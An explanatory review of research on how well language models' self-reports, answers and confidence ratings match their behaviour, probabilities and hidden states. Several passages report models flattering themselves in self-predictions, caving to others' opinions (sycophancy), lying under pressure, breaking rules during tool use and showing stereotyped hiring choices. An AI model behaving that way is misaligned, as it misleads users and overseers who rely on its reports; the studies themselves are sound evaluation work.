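For guardedness, $r_{yy}$ was 0.62 and the ceiling about 0.78, so noise in the ratings can't explain a correlation of -0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. For verbosity, $r_{yy}$ was only 0.31, which puts the ceiling at about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71% of that. Verbosity is therefore the best candidate for a trait that models report accurately. But the confidence interval for that correlation runs from -0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

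The gap counts against using the questionnaire to predict behaviour, but it doesn't mean the answers were random. Every trait had an $\alpha$ of at least 0.93, so the questionnaire measures something stable, which may just be how a model describes itself on a rating scale. A model's self-description also depends on the question format. Sixty of the 300 items were short scenarios with four options, and the models' ranking on these was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items for the same topics (mean correlation -0.07). The behavioural evidence is also limited, because twenty chat prompts cover little of what models do. A self-description might be more accurate about situations the prompts didn't bring up.

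For responsiveness, the AI judges' ratings correlated 0.53 with the self-reports, so a researcher who relied on those ratings alone would have called the self-reports valid. Perhaps the self-reports and the AI ratings reflect a similar idea of a good assistant, one that people don't quite share. Length and formatting don't explain the agreement, because the correlation rose to 0.67 when Contreras controlled for them. The difference between the 0.53 correlation for AI judges and the 0.18 for people is still fragile. It had a p-value of 0.04 in a single uncorrected test, and with 25 models Contreras couldn't rule out that the judges and the people were tracking the same quality with different amounts of noise.

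### Questionnaire statements turned into requests for advice

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues matched the questions more closely to the behaviour. They took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from established questionnaires and reworded them to describe the advice a model gives. For example, a statement about trying to see the other person's side when angry became one about recommending this to others. They kept the 155 statements that still made sense. An AI model then wrote 16 scenarios for each, in which a user has to choose between an action that fits the statement and one that goes against it.

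In one scenario, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone who judged it preferred to wait, while Grok 4 told the user to book. The final set had 2,262 scenarios. Three people checked each one, and ten others chose the better action.

Twenty-five models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered each scenario 20 times. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the action each reply recommended, a much simpler task than rating responsiveness. Its labels matched the researchers' own on all 100 replies they checked.

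Taubenfeld and colleagues compared the models' advice with the models' self-reports using only scenarios on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. When nearly everyone agrees, the situation may determine the advice regardless of the adviser's leanings. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, below 4 out of 7, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

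This contrast is less decisive than it looks. The two numbers have no common scale, and how often a model gives impulsive advice depends partly on which dilemmas it faces, so a rate above 50% doesn't strictly contradict a rating of 3 out of 7. The rankings are better evidence. Models with higher self-ratings on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement didn't reliably go with more advice that matched it, and for several traits it went with less. The paper plots these relationships without giving correlation coefficients, so readers can't tell whether they are weaker or stronger than those Contreras found.

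The results also come from models that had to choose. The prompt required exactly one recommendation in no more than two sentences, because most models otherwise tended to say that both options were possible.

### Why broad traits predict single acts weakly

General tendencies are poor predictors of single acts in people too. Correlations between a Big Five trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. An outgoing person may leave a particular party early because of a headache or an early train, and a personality questionnaire doesn't ask about either. Over many occasions such influences tend to cancel out. If each act correlates $r$ with the trait, and the acts correlate $\rho$ with one another, the average of $k$ acts correlates with the trait at

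$$R = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

If $r$ is 0.20 and the acts have nothing in common except the trait, then $\rho = 0.20^2 = 0.04$, and the average of 25 acts correlates 0.71 with the trait. A questionnaire that predicts single acts poorly may therefore predict average behaviour over a long period well. This defence doesn't help the self-reports in Contreras's study much, because the ratings there were already averages over many replies.

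Researchers who want to predict a single act can ask about that act instead. The Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen set out in 1991, holds that people mostly do what they intend, and that three things shape an intention: the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel to do it (the subjective norm), and how far they believe they can do it (perceived behavioural control). The questions specify the target, action, context and time, as in "I intend to run in the park before work tomorrow". In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

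### When specific questions predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to 11 models in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. The models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model did four tasks. In a card game, it decided how many cards to turn over, when some carried rewards and others penalties. The sycophancy task measured how often the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after reading someone else's conflicting opinion. In the honesty task, the model answered factual questions and stated its confidence, then stated its confidence again when reviewing its answers. The fourth task was a word-sorting test of implicit bias.

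The questions were about a particular way of doing the task, such as playing the card game cautiously, which the researchers called a policy. Each task had two policies, and the researchers tested each model on both under 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and instructions. This gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per model and task. The researchers scored behaviour by how well the model's choices in the task fitted the policy, without using human raters. They then correlated these scores with the self-reports, first when both came from the same conversation and then when each came from a separate one.

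| Task | Self-report used | Correlation in the same conversation | Correlation in separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | -0.07 | -0.02 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | -0.59 | -0.66 | 0.98 |

In a shared conversation, the pooled correlation for the first three tasks was 0.40, within the range found in people. The correlation for Big Five scores was at most 0.07 on the same tasks. In separate conversations, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation overall.

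The last column of the table helps explain the collapse for sycophancy. The models' self-reports on that task were fairly similar in both settings (0.59), but their behaviour differed. After answering questions about independent judgment in the same conversation, models almost never gave way to the other opinion. When the questions were in a different conversation, several models that had held firm gave way 75–100% of the time. The questions had worked as a weak instruction. A safety test that put the questionnaire and the task in one conversation would make such a model look much less sycophantic than it would be with users.

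The human figure of 0.47 is also not directly comparable, because it comes from comparing different people, whereas these correlations compare one model with itself under different settings. When Kocielnik and colleagues compared the average scores of the 11 models, only one of seven relationships between specific self-reports and behaviour was distinguishable from zero. Someone choosing between two models therefore can't infer from the 0.40 that the one that describes itself as more cautious will behave more cautiously.

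Another check compared each model's answers under the two opposing policies in the same setting, which removes any general tendency to give high or low ratings. The correlation rose to 0.46 for the card game but vanished for sycophancy, even within a single conversation (-0.02). For implicit bias it changed sign, from -0.59 to 0.16. The researchers had likened the negative correlation to people showing more of a bias when they try hard to suppress it, but a correlation that reverses under a reasonable reanalysis is weak support for that interpretation. The honesty result can't be checked this way because its two policies aren't opposites.

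Giving the models characters to play didn't restore the link between self-reports and behaviour. With 30 characters, self-reports usually became more consistent between conversations, but their correlation with behaviour in separate conversations rose only from -0.07 to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty.

### Accurate predictions without self-knowledge

A model that predicts its own behaviour correctly may be drawing on general knowledge about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models, running Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without reasoning. Nine evaluations measured behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. For sycophancy, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when challenged, in each of many school and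 university subjects. They then asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with its actual rates across subjects.

The models' predictions about themselves correlated 0.04 with their behaviour when they were given only a description of the situation. The correlation was higher when they were asked which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour (0.22) and when they were shown the exact test questions (0.24). But when they were shown the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", their answers predicted their own behaviour just as well (0.28). The average of the other models' self-predictions correlated 0.35 with a model's behaviour, and the average of the other models' actual behaviour correlated 0.53.

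Despite these figures, the models did have individual tendencies to describe. On the evaluations of rule-breaking during tool use, up to about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Asking a model about itself had only one consistent effect, which was to make its predictions more flattering. It predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for itself than for AI agents in general.

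Other studies find some accuracy in self-reports, though not much. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models picked the option that best described their usual conduct on 23 aspects of everyday tasks, and their choices only partly matched what they did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asked models narrower questions, such as whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer. The models showed measurable skill but scored well below the maximum, and training improved their scores. Tests across different models suggested that the training made models better at predicting behaviour without giving them special access to the causes of their outputs.

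*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) offers a possible reason for the separation. The researchers altered the hidden states of mid-size open-weight models and found that the changes that affected self-reports about risk were nearly independent of those that affected risky choices. Changes derived from descriptions of a risk-taking character affected the self-reports but almost never the choices. If larger models work the same way, a developer could train a model to describe itself as cautious without making it behave more cautiously.

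### Denied bias and stereotyped word pairs

The tendency to give flattering answers is a particular problem when people or models are asked about prejudice. Psychologists therefore often use the Implicit Association Test, which measures reaction times instead of asking for opinions. People sort words into four categories using two keys, each shared by two categories. If someone sorts "tulip" as a flower faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words, psychologists infer that the person associates flowers with pleasantness. Many people who profess egalitarian views show stereotyped associations on versions of the test about race or gender.

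Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted the test for models whose internals they couldn't see. The journal version came out in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. The task is the one described earlier, in which a model writes "Julia" or "Ben" after each word in a mixed list. If $p_{\text{home}}$ is the share of home words that it pairs with Julia, and $p_{\text{office}}$ the share of office words that it pairs with Ben, the score is

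$$\text{bias} = p_{\text{home}} + p_{\text{office}} - 1$$

A model that assigns six of seven home words to Julia and five of seven office words to Ben scores $6/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.57$. A model that writes "Julia" after every word scores $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, so a response bias towards one name cancels out, as it does in a questionnaire with balanced keying.

On average, eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, made word associations that matched 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one response, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". On an existing bias benchmark, when a question invited a stereotyped guess, GPT-4 correctly answered 98% of the time that it lacked enough information. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports the same difference between answers to direct questions and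 word pairings for the labels "transgender" and "cisgender".

It is less clear that the word pairs measure bias, because a person who rejects a stereotype still knows it and could use it in such a task. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a model to score zero, because such a model might be unable to recognise stereotypes. They also warn against comparing models' scores with people's, because a model sorts the words openly and the task doesn't involve reaction times.

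Psychologists have a similar dispute about the human test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) contrasts the traditional view that the test reveals attitudes people can't or won't express with a newer view that it reflects which things occur together in a person's surroundings. Simple programs that learn word meanings from co-occurrence in ordinary text reproduce many of the human associations, even though nobody supposes these programs hold attitudes.

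Apsel and Jones also ran the word-pair test on newer models, with and without reasoning before the answer. They used 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study. Reasoning cut the average score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's models showed a similar drop, from 0.41 for GPT-4.1 to 0.13 for o3, though these are two different models. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 barely changed.

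Claude presumably knew the same stereotypes in both conditions, so the score can't measure that knowledge alone. It also depends on how the model uses the knowledge, and reasoning may have helped Claude recognise the test. A second experiment fits this reading, because reasoning did not similarly reduce the associations of words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but often appears near words like "damage". In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the stereotypes in its own word pairs when asked how it might be wrong. GPT-4 had largely failed to notice them when Bai and colleagues asked it to check its responses, so whether a model recognises the problem may depend on the prompt's wording or the model's version.

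Decisions are stronger evidence of bias, because a model can know a stereotype without using it when recommending people for jobs. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then suggest which should apply for an executive position and which for a secretarial one. It tended to suggest the secretarial job for the Black candidate. Across a range of such decisions, the odds of a discriminatory choice were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point increase in the word-pair score.

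But GPT-4 did the word pairs and the decision in a single prompt, so part of that relationship may come from repeating a pattern it had just written, as with the sycophancy questions. The decisions also required it to compare two people, and it showed less bias, though still some, when the researchers asked for a yes or no about one person. GPT-4's rejection of the claim that women are bad at managing people is good evidence of how it answers that question, but an employer who wants to use a model for hiring would need to test it on hiring decisions, in conversations that contain neither the questionnaire nor the word list.

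## Asking what a model knows, compared with reading its probabilities

Knowledge of grammar is easier to check than a trait such as caution, because researchers can compare a model's answers with its probabilities. They can ask the model which of two sentences is correct, then see which one it is more likely to write.

### One pair of sentences, tested both ways

The comparison usually starts with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in a feature that makes one of them ungrammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

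One method compares string probabilities. The string probability of a sentence is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Both sentences begin with "Every child", so those words don't affect the comparison. Suppose the model then gives "has" a probability of 2% and "have" 0.04% (invented figures), and that "studied" is equally probable after either. The grammatical sentence is then 50 times as probable as the other, a difference of about 3.9 in natural logarithms, and the researcher counts the pair as correct without asking the model a question.

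The other method is to ask. The prompt shows both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, and asks which is better English. The researcher reads off the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Because models often favour one label or position, the researcher asks again with the sentences in the opposite order. Let $p_1$ be the prompt with the "has" sentence first, and $p_2$ the prompt with it second. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, average the two results:

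$$\Delta_{\text{asked}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_1)}{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_1)} + \log\frac{P(\text{"2"} \mid p_2)}{P(\text{"1"} \mid p_2)}\right]$$

Suppose the correct answer is "1" in the first order and "2" in the second, and the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 40%. The log odds of the correct answer are then 2.20 and -0.41, which average 0.90. The model's more likely answer in the second order is wrong, but the pair counts as correct because the average is positive. A bias towards "1" raises the first log odds and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out in the average.

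Linguists had compared the probabilities that models assign to minimal pairs since at least 2016. By 2023 some had begun asking chatbots about grammar instead, and Hu and Levy tested whether the two methods give the same result. They used six models from the GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 series, on tasks that ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave a higher score than asking. Asking worked better when the prompt showed both sentences than when the model had to judge one alone. The answers correlated more weakly with the probabilities as the questions became less like next-word prediction.

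To answer a question about grammar correctly, a model has to know the grammar, understand the question and report the result. The last two demands can hide what it knows. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge. They suggested treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance, following linguists' distinction between what speakers know and what they do on a particular occasion.

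### A dispute in which the method changed the verdict

In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) tested two GPT-3 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, and an early ChatGPT by asking them "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" Each model judged 80 sentences ten times each. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, and half of the sentences were ungrammatical.

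The models were right 57% of the time, barely better than guessing. They answered yes to 74.7% of the questions. Davinci-003 answered yes to 89.1%, so it accepted nearly all the grammatical sentences and most of the ungrammatical ones. The models' answers were also inconsistent. On average, about two of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the model's more common answer. The 80 English speakers who judged the same sentences were much better at rejecting the ungrammatical ones, and their answers became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

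Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same kind of sentence. They wrote a counterpart for each of the 80 sentences to make minimal pairs, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences in each pair. By this measure, davinci-002 and davinci-003 scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The trophy that the athlete won was stolen". People had scored only 47.1% on the centre-embedded sentences. The more probable a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more likely people had been to accept it.

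They also noticed that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. When they gave the models the same instructions as people, the bias towards yes disappeared in all of them except davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then did better than people, while both davinci models stayed near chance. Yet the davinci models' knowledge of grammar looked close to perfect when researchers read their probabilities, which makes them the clearest case of the result depending on the method.

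In their *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024), the original team objected that choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one. People can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without seeing a corrected version. If string probability reflects grammar, a probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they could find classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, almost exactly the accuracy they had found by asking the models. They also found a scoring error in the new answers, in which a whole sentence followed by the letter C had been counted as a correct "C". They give one example and no count, so it's unclear how much this affected the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

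### What else a string probability contains

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why no cut-off works. The probability of a sentence $s$ depends on what it means as well as on whether it is grammatical:

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here $m$ is a message that someone might want to express, and $g$ is 1 if they express it grammatically and 0 if they make an error. An unusual message has a low $P(m)$, which can outweigh the effect of grammar. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon. The two sentences of a good minimal pair express nearly the same message, so the difference between their probabilities mostly reflects grammar.

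Length and word frequency have similar effects. Each further token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a long grammatical sentence usually ends up less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Rare words lower it too. A common correction averages over the $N$ tokens and subtracts how common each token is in text generally:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\log P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}) - \log P(w_n)\right]$$

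The correction helped only a little on GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B. The researchers measured how well the scores separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Neither raw probability nor any corrected version exceeded 0.75 when they pooled all the sentences. The same models chose the grammatical sentence in about 80% of minimal pairs.

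The cut-off's failure is therefore weak evidence against the davinci models. Sentences vary so much in message and length that the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical ones would overlap just as much in a model that had learned the rules as in one that hadn't. Minimal pairs do distinguish these two kinds of model. But the critics are right that string probability alone can't be used to judge whether a single sentence is grammatical, as people do when a linguist asks them.

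The method also doesn't work on closed models that don't return token probabilities. OpenAI stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted.

### Do a model's answers report its own probabilities?

If a model answered questions about grammar by using its own probabilities, asking it could reasonably replace reading them. Such a model would have what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that nobody else has. People know that they are hungry, for example, without observing their own behavior.

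Song and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 1,048 minimal pairs. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two sentences in a pair, and also asked the model about them, using eight wordings of the question. All the models scored above chance by both methods. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better by string probability, as Hu and Levy would have predicted, while those with 70 billion or more did better when asked.

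Although both methods gave mostly correct results, they often disagreed about which pairs a model got right. Two accurate methods agree often by chance alone, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. If each method were right on 85% of the pairs and their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 74.5% of them. Kappa was around 0.25 across models and wordings. In this example, that would mean 81% agreement, only slightly more than chance.

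A low kappa doesn't rule out privileged access, since a model's answers might still match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But that would be weak evidence on its own, because models with different training have different probabilities, and a model could predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. The researchers therefore included near-identical models, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random seed used to start training. A model with privileged access should predict its own probabilities better than it predicts those of a near-identical model.

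The researchers correlated each model's answers with every model's probabilities, including its own, on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed. A model's answers correlated no better with its own probabilities than with those of a very similar model. After adjusting for similarity between models, the researchers found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. They also found no advantage for a model's own probabilities in a simpler task, choosing the next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random word sequences. An analysis of only the largest models gave the same result.

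This is good evidence against a large self-advantage in these models. A small one is harder to rule out, because the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar test, which leaves little room for a difference to show. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently. Still, the large models were more accurate when asked, so the answers seem to draw on real knowledge of grammar, though that knowledge seems partly separate from what determines the probabilities.

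### When asking gives the better result

The newest comparison, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026), makes it harder to treat string probability as the true measure of what a model knows. It tested whether models know how emphasis changes meaning. Suppose Mary gave one book to her teacher, another to her friend, and nothing else to anyone. "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is then true, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. The test had 282 such pairs and showed the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

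All 17 models, from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, scored above chance by string probability, and the small ones scored lower when asked directly. Some of the larger ones scored much higher when asked to choose between the two sentences than they did by string probability. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3%, the highest score by any method. None of the models had more than 35 billion parameters, so the 70-billion mark in Song's study isn't a fixed threshold. Asking for a yes or no about each sentence separately generally worked less well than asking for a choice.

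Pasternak suggests that models rarely put a word in bold or capitals unprompted, so both sentences have low probabilities for reasons unrelated to meaning. When the question includes the sentences, the model doesn't have to produce the odd formatting. If that is right, stranger formatting should lower accuracy by string probability more than accuracy by the model's choices. Pasternak replaced the bold and capitals with random strings of symbols around the emphasized word, and accuracy by string probability did fall more than accuracy by choices, even after allowing for its higher starting point in many models. Choices were significantly more accurate than string probability in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and question wording, up from five with bold and capitals.

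The study covers only one part of grammar, but its explanation probably applies to other text that a model can understand but would seldom write, such as nonsense or offensive language. Pasternak compares the two methods to tests of production and comprehension. A person may understand a dialect without speaking it, and nobody would treat either test alone as the true measure of what the person knows.

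### Evidence that models can report some internal states

Other researchers have found signs of privileged access. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict features of its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as the second character of its answer to a prompt. The model predicted itself more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) interprets this as suggesting that the first model used internal information that its behaviour alone doesn't reveal. Song and colleagues reply that the two models weren't matched for similarity, so they may have differed in other ways. The first model also needed special training, so the experiment provides little evidence about ordinary models.

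In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a more direct test called concept injection. The experimenter adds a pattern representing a concept to a model's hidden states, then asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. Nothing in the prompt hints at the concept, so the model can't infer it from the text. Models could sometimes detect the added concept, but the ability was modest and inconsistent.

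*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out Lindsey's four requirements for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state changes the report. That influence must be internal, which excludes cases where a model infers something odd about itself from strange words it has just written. The model must also represent that it is in the state. If an injected pattern for "bread" simply makes the word "bread" more likely, the report fails this last requirement even though it looks right.

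The same study kept the visible text fixed and changed where the experimenters injected the pattern. It found internal components that affect whether a model reports an intervention and which position it names. This supports the causal requirement. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that components involved in detecting injected patterns also help to report signals that arise within the model. This suggests that detecting an injected pattern and reporting an ordinary state are not entirely separate skills. But the paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without extra training.

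Some apparent successes have simpler explanations. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could identify its own temperature setting after writing a sentence. In later experiments, models guessed their own temperature no better than that of other models (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes that the models had relied on surface cues in the text, which anyone could use.

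A model can also learn to describe its own hidden states better than another model can describe them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this to the model's design, since a model already computes with its own kind of vectors and another model would first have to learn to translate them. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) calls for evidence about the mechanism in addition to accurate self-reports.

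These findings are compatible with Song's. A model may sometimes detect a pattern that an experimenter has forced into its hidden states and still answer questions about a sentence without using its own probabilities. Song's test is more relevant to researchers who want to know whether answers about grammar can replace probability readings.

### Knowledge in hidden states that the output doesn't show

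A model's hidden states may contain information that its answers and probabilities don't make clear. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether the hidden states of six base models distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They took 50,000 sentences from news and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe on each model's hidden states to tell the originals from the damaged copies.

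On three English tests of grammar, the probe separated grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones better than string probability did. It did worse on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility, as expected if it was detecting grammaticality rather than plausibility. Its scores correlated weakly to moderately with string probability (0.09 to 0.47).

In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) tested whether such a probe detects probability rather than grammaticality. They trained it on grammatical sentences that the model found improbable and ungrammatical ones that it found probable. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and so would have failed on new sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the 25 models. The probes didn't completely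 separate grammaticality from other properties, because about 11% of those trained on grammar also worked on sets of sentences that differed in something else, such as plausibility.

Li and Kim also found a smaller advantage for probing over string probability than Wang and colleagues did. On minimal pairs, Li and Kim's probe was up to 13.4 points worse than string probability in small models and up to 6.9 points better in larger ones. They used a simpler probe and always read the final layer, while Wang and colleagues chose the layer that worked best, usually one in the middle. The amount of hidden knowledge researchers find therefore depends partly on which probe and layer they use.

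The same reasoning applies to facts. To show that a model holds a fact it doesn't express, a researcher has to find questions that the model gets wrong and show that a probe trained on other questions still ranks the true answers above the false ones. Marks and Tegmark built a truth probe in 2024 with a method that Li and Kim later used. Truth probes like this one are evidence of unexpressed knowledge only if the model also fails to give the right answers. They may also be detecting expert belief instead of truth.

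A model's reports about itself may omit information in a similar way. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work by Vogel suggesting that models may suppress a sign of an injected concept in their written answers, although a researcher can recover it from the scores behind those answers. If so, counting only the written answers would underestimate what the models detect.

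### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

When a researcher can't see a model's probabilities or hidden states, the simplest way to judge how far to trust a factual answer is to ask the model how confident it is. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared models' confidence ratings with their accuracy on 38 tasks, ranging from coding and mathematics to recognizing emotions. It tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with the effort the task took, its ability to do the task, how well it understood the task, and three emotional qualities such as pleasantness.

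Both large and small models rated their confidence too high for their accuracy. In most models, ratings of effort or ability separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, measured by the same AUC as before. Using each model's most informative rating instead of its confidence raised the AUC by between 0.07 and 0.10 on average. Part of that gain probably comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. But effort also improved predictions that already used confidence, and it was less over-optimistic, so selection doesn't explain all of the advantage. Effort was most useful for tasks that required reasoning, while ability and confidence were more useful for recalling facts.

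String probability isn't always a better guide to factual accuracy than asking the model. A model can word the same answer in many ways, and the probability of each wording depends on its words as well as on whether the answer is right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier work in which the stated confidence of models trained on human feedback matched accuracy better than their token probabilities did.

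None of this requires the model to observe itself. A high effort rating may just mean that the question looks hard, which another model could judge equally well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on where the ratings come from. Someone deciding which answers to check can still use the ratings if they have compared them with accuracy on similar questions.

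## How comparison tasks turn choices into scales and maps

When a model rates its confidence at 8 out of 10, the number has no fixed meaning. Another model's 8 may go with much lower accuracy, and the step from 8 to 9 may not equal the step from 4 to 5. In a comparison task, the subject only chooses which of two weights is heavier, or which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. The researcher then calculates numbers from many such choices, which is called scaling. Scaling can place items on a line or produce a concept map, where concepts the subject treats as similar lie close together.

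### From choices to positions on a line

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, showed how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of a handwriting specimen. His method relies on people being inconsistent. Someone who compares the same two specimens many times won't always prefer the same one, because each specimen seems a little better on some occasions than on others. Thurstone defined his scale so that these impressions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and took its centre as the specimen's position. People often confuse specimens that lie close together and rarely confuse distant ones, so the share of comparisons that A wins indicates how far it is from B:

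$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

$S_A$ and $S_B$ are the positions, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the spreads of the impressions, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions on the same occasion. The value $x_{AB}$ is the percentage of wins converted into standard deviations of the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 84% becomes 1.0.

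In the simplest version of the law, all the spreads are equal and the impressions are uncorrelated, so the square root is the same for every pair. Using it as the unit makes the gap equal to $x_{AB}$. Suppose A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time. The gaps are about 1.0 and 0.5, so A lies 1.5 units above C and should beat C about 93% of the time. If A actually beats C only 75% of the time, the three items don't fit on one line under these assumptions.

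Comparing three items in pairs gives three percentages, but only two gaps separate the items on a scale, so one percentage is left as a check. Ten items give 45 percentages and nine gaps, which leaves 36 percentages as checks. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone wrote that his unit was frankly subjective but that the law of comparative judgment still provided "formal checks of internal consistency".

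Some failures are hard to detect this way. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gave an example in which B beats A and C beats B, each 71% of the time. The gap between B and C is still one and a half times the gap between A and B, because impressions of the better specimens vary more. The simple version would make the gaps equal and predict that C beats A 86.6% of the time, while the full law predicts 84.5%. A researcher would need well over a thousand comparisons of A and C to tell these predictions apart reliably.

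Very lopsided results are also a poor basis for measurement. A change from 98% to 99% moves the estimated gap by 0.27 units, while a change from 50% to 51% moves it by only 0.025. Thurstone therefore gave extreme percentages less weight.

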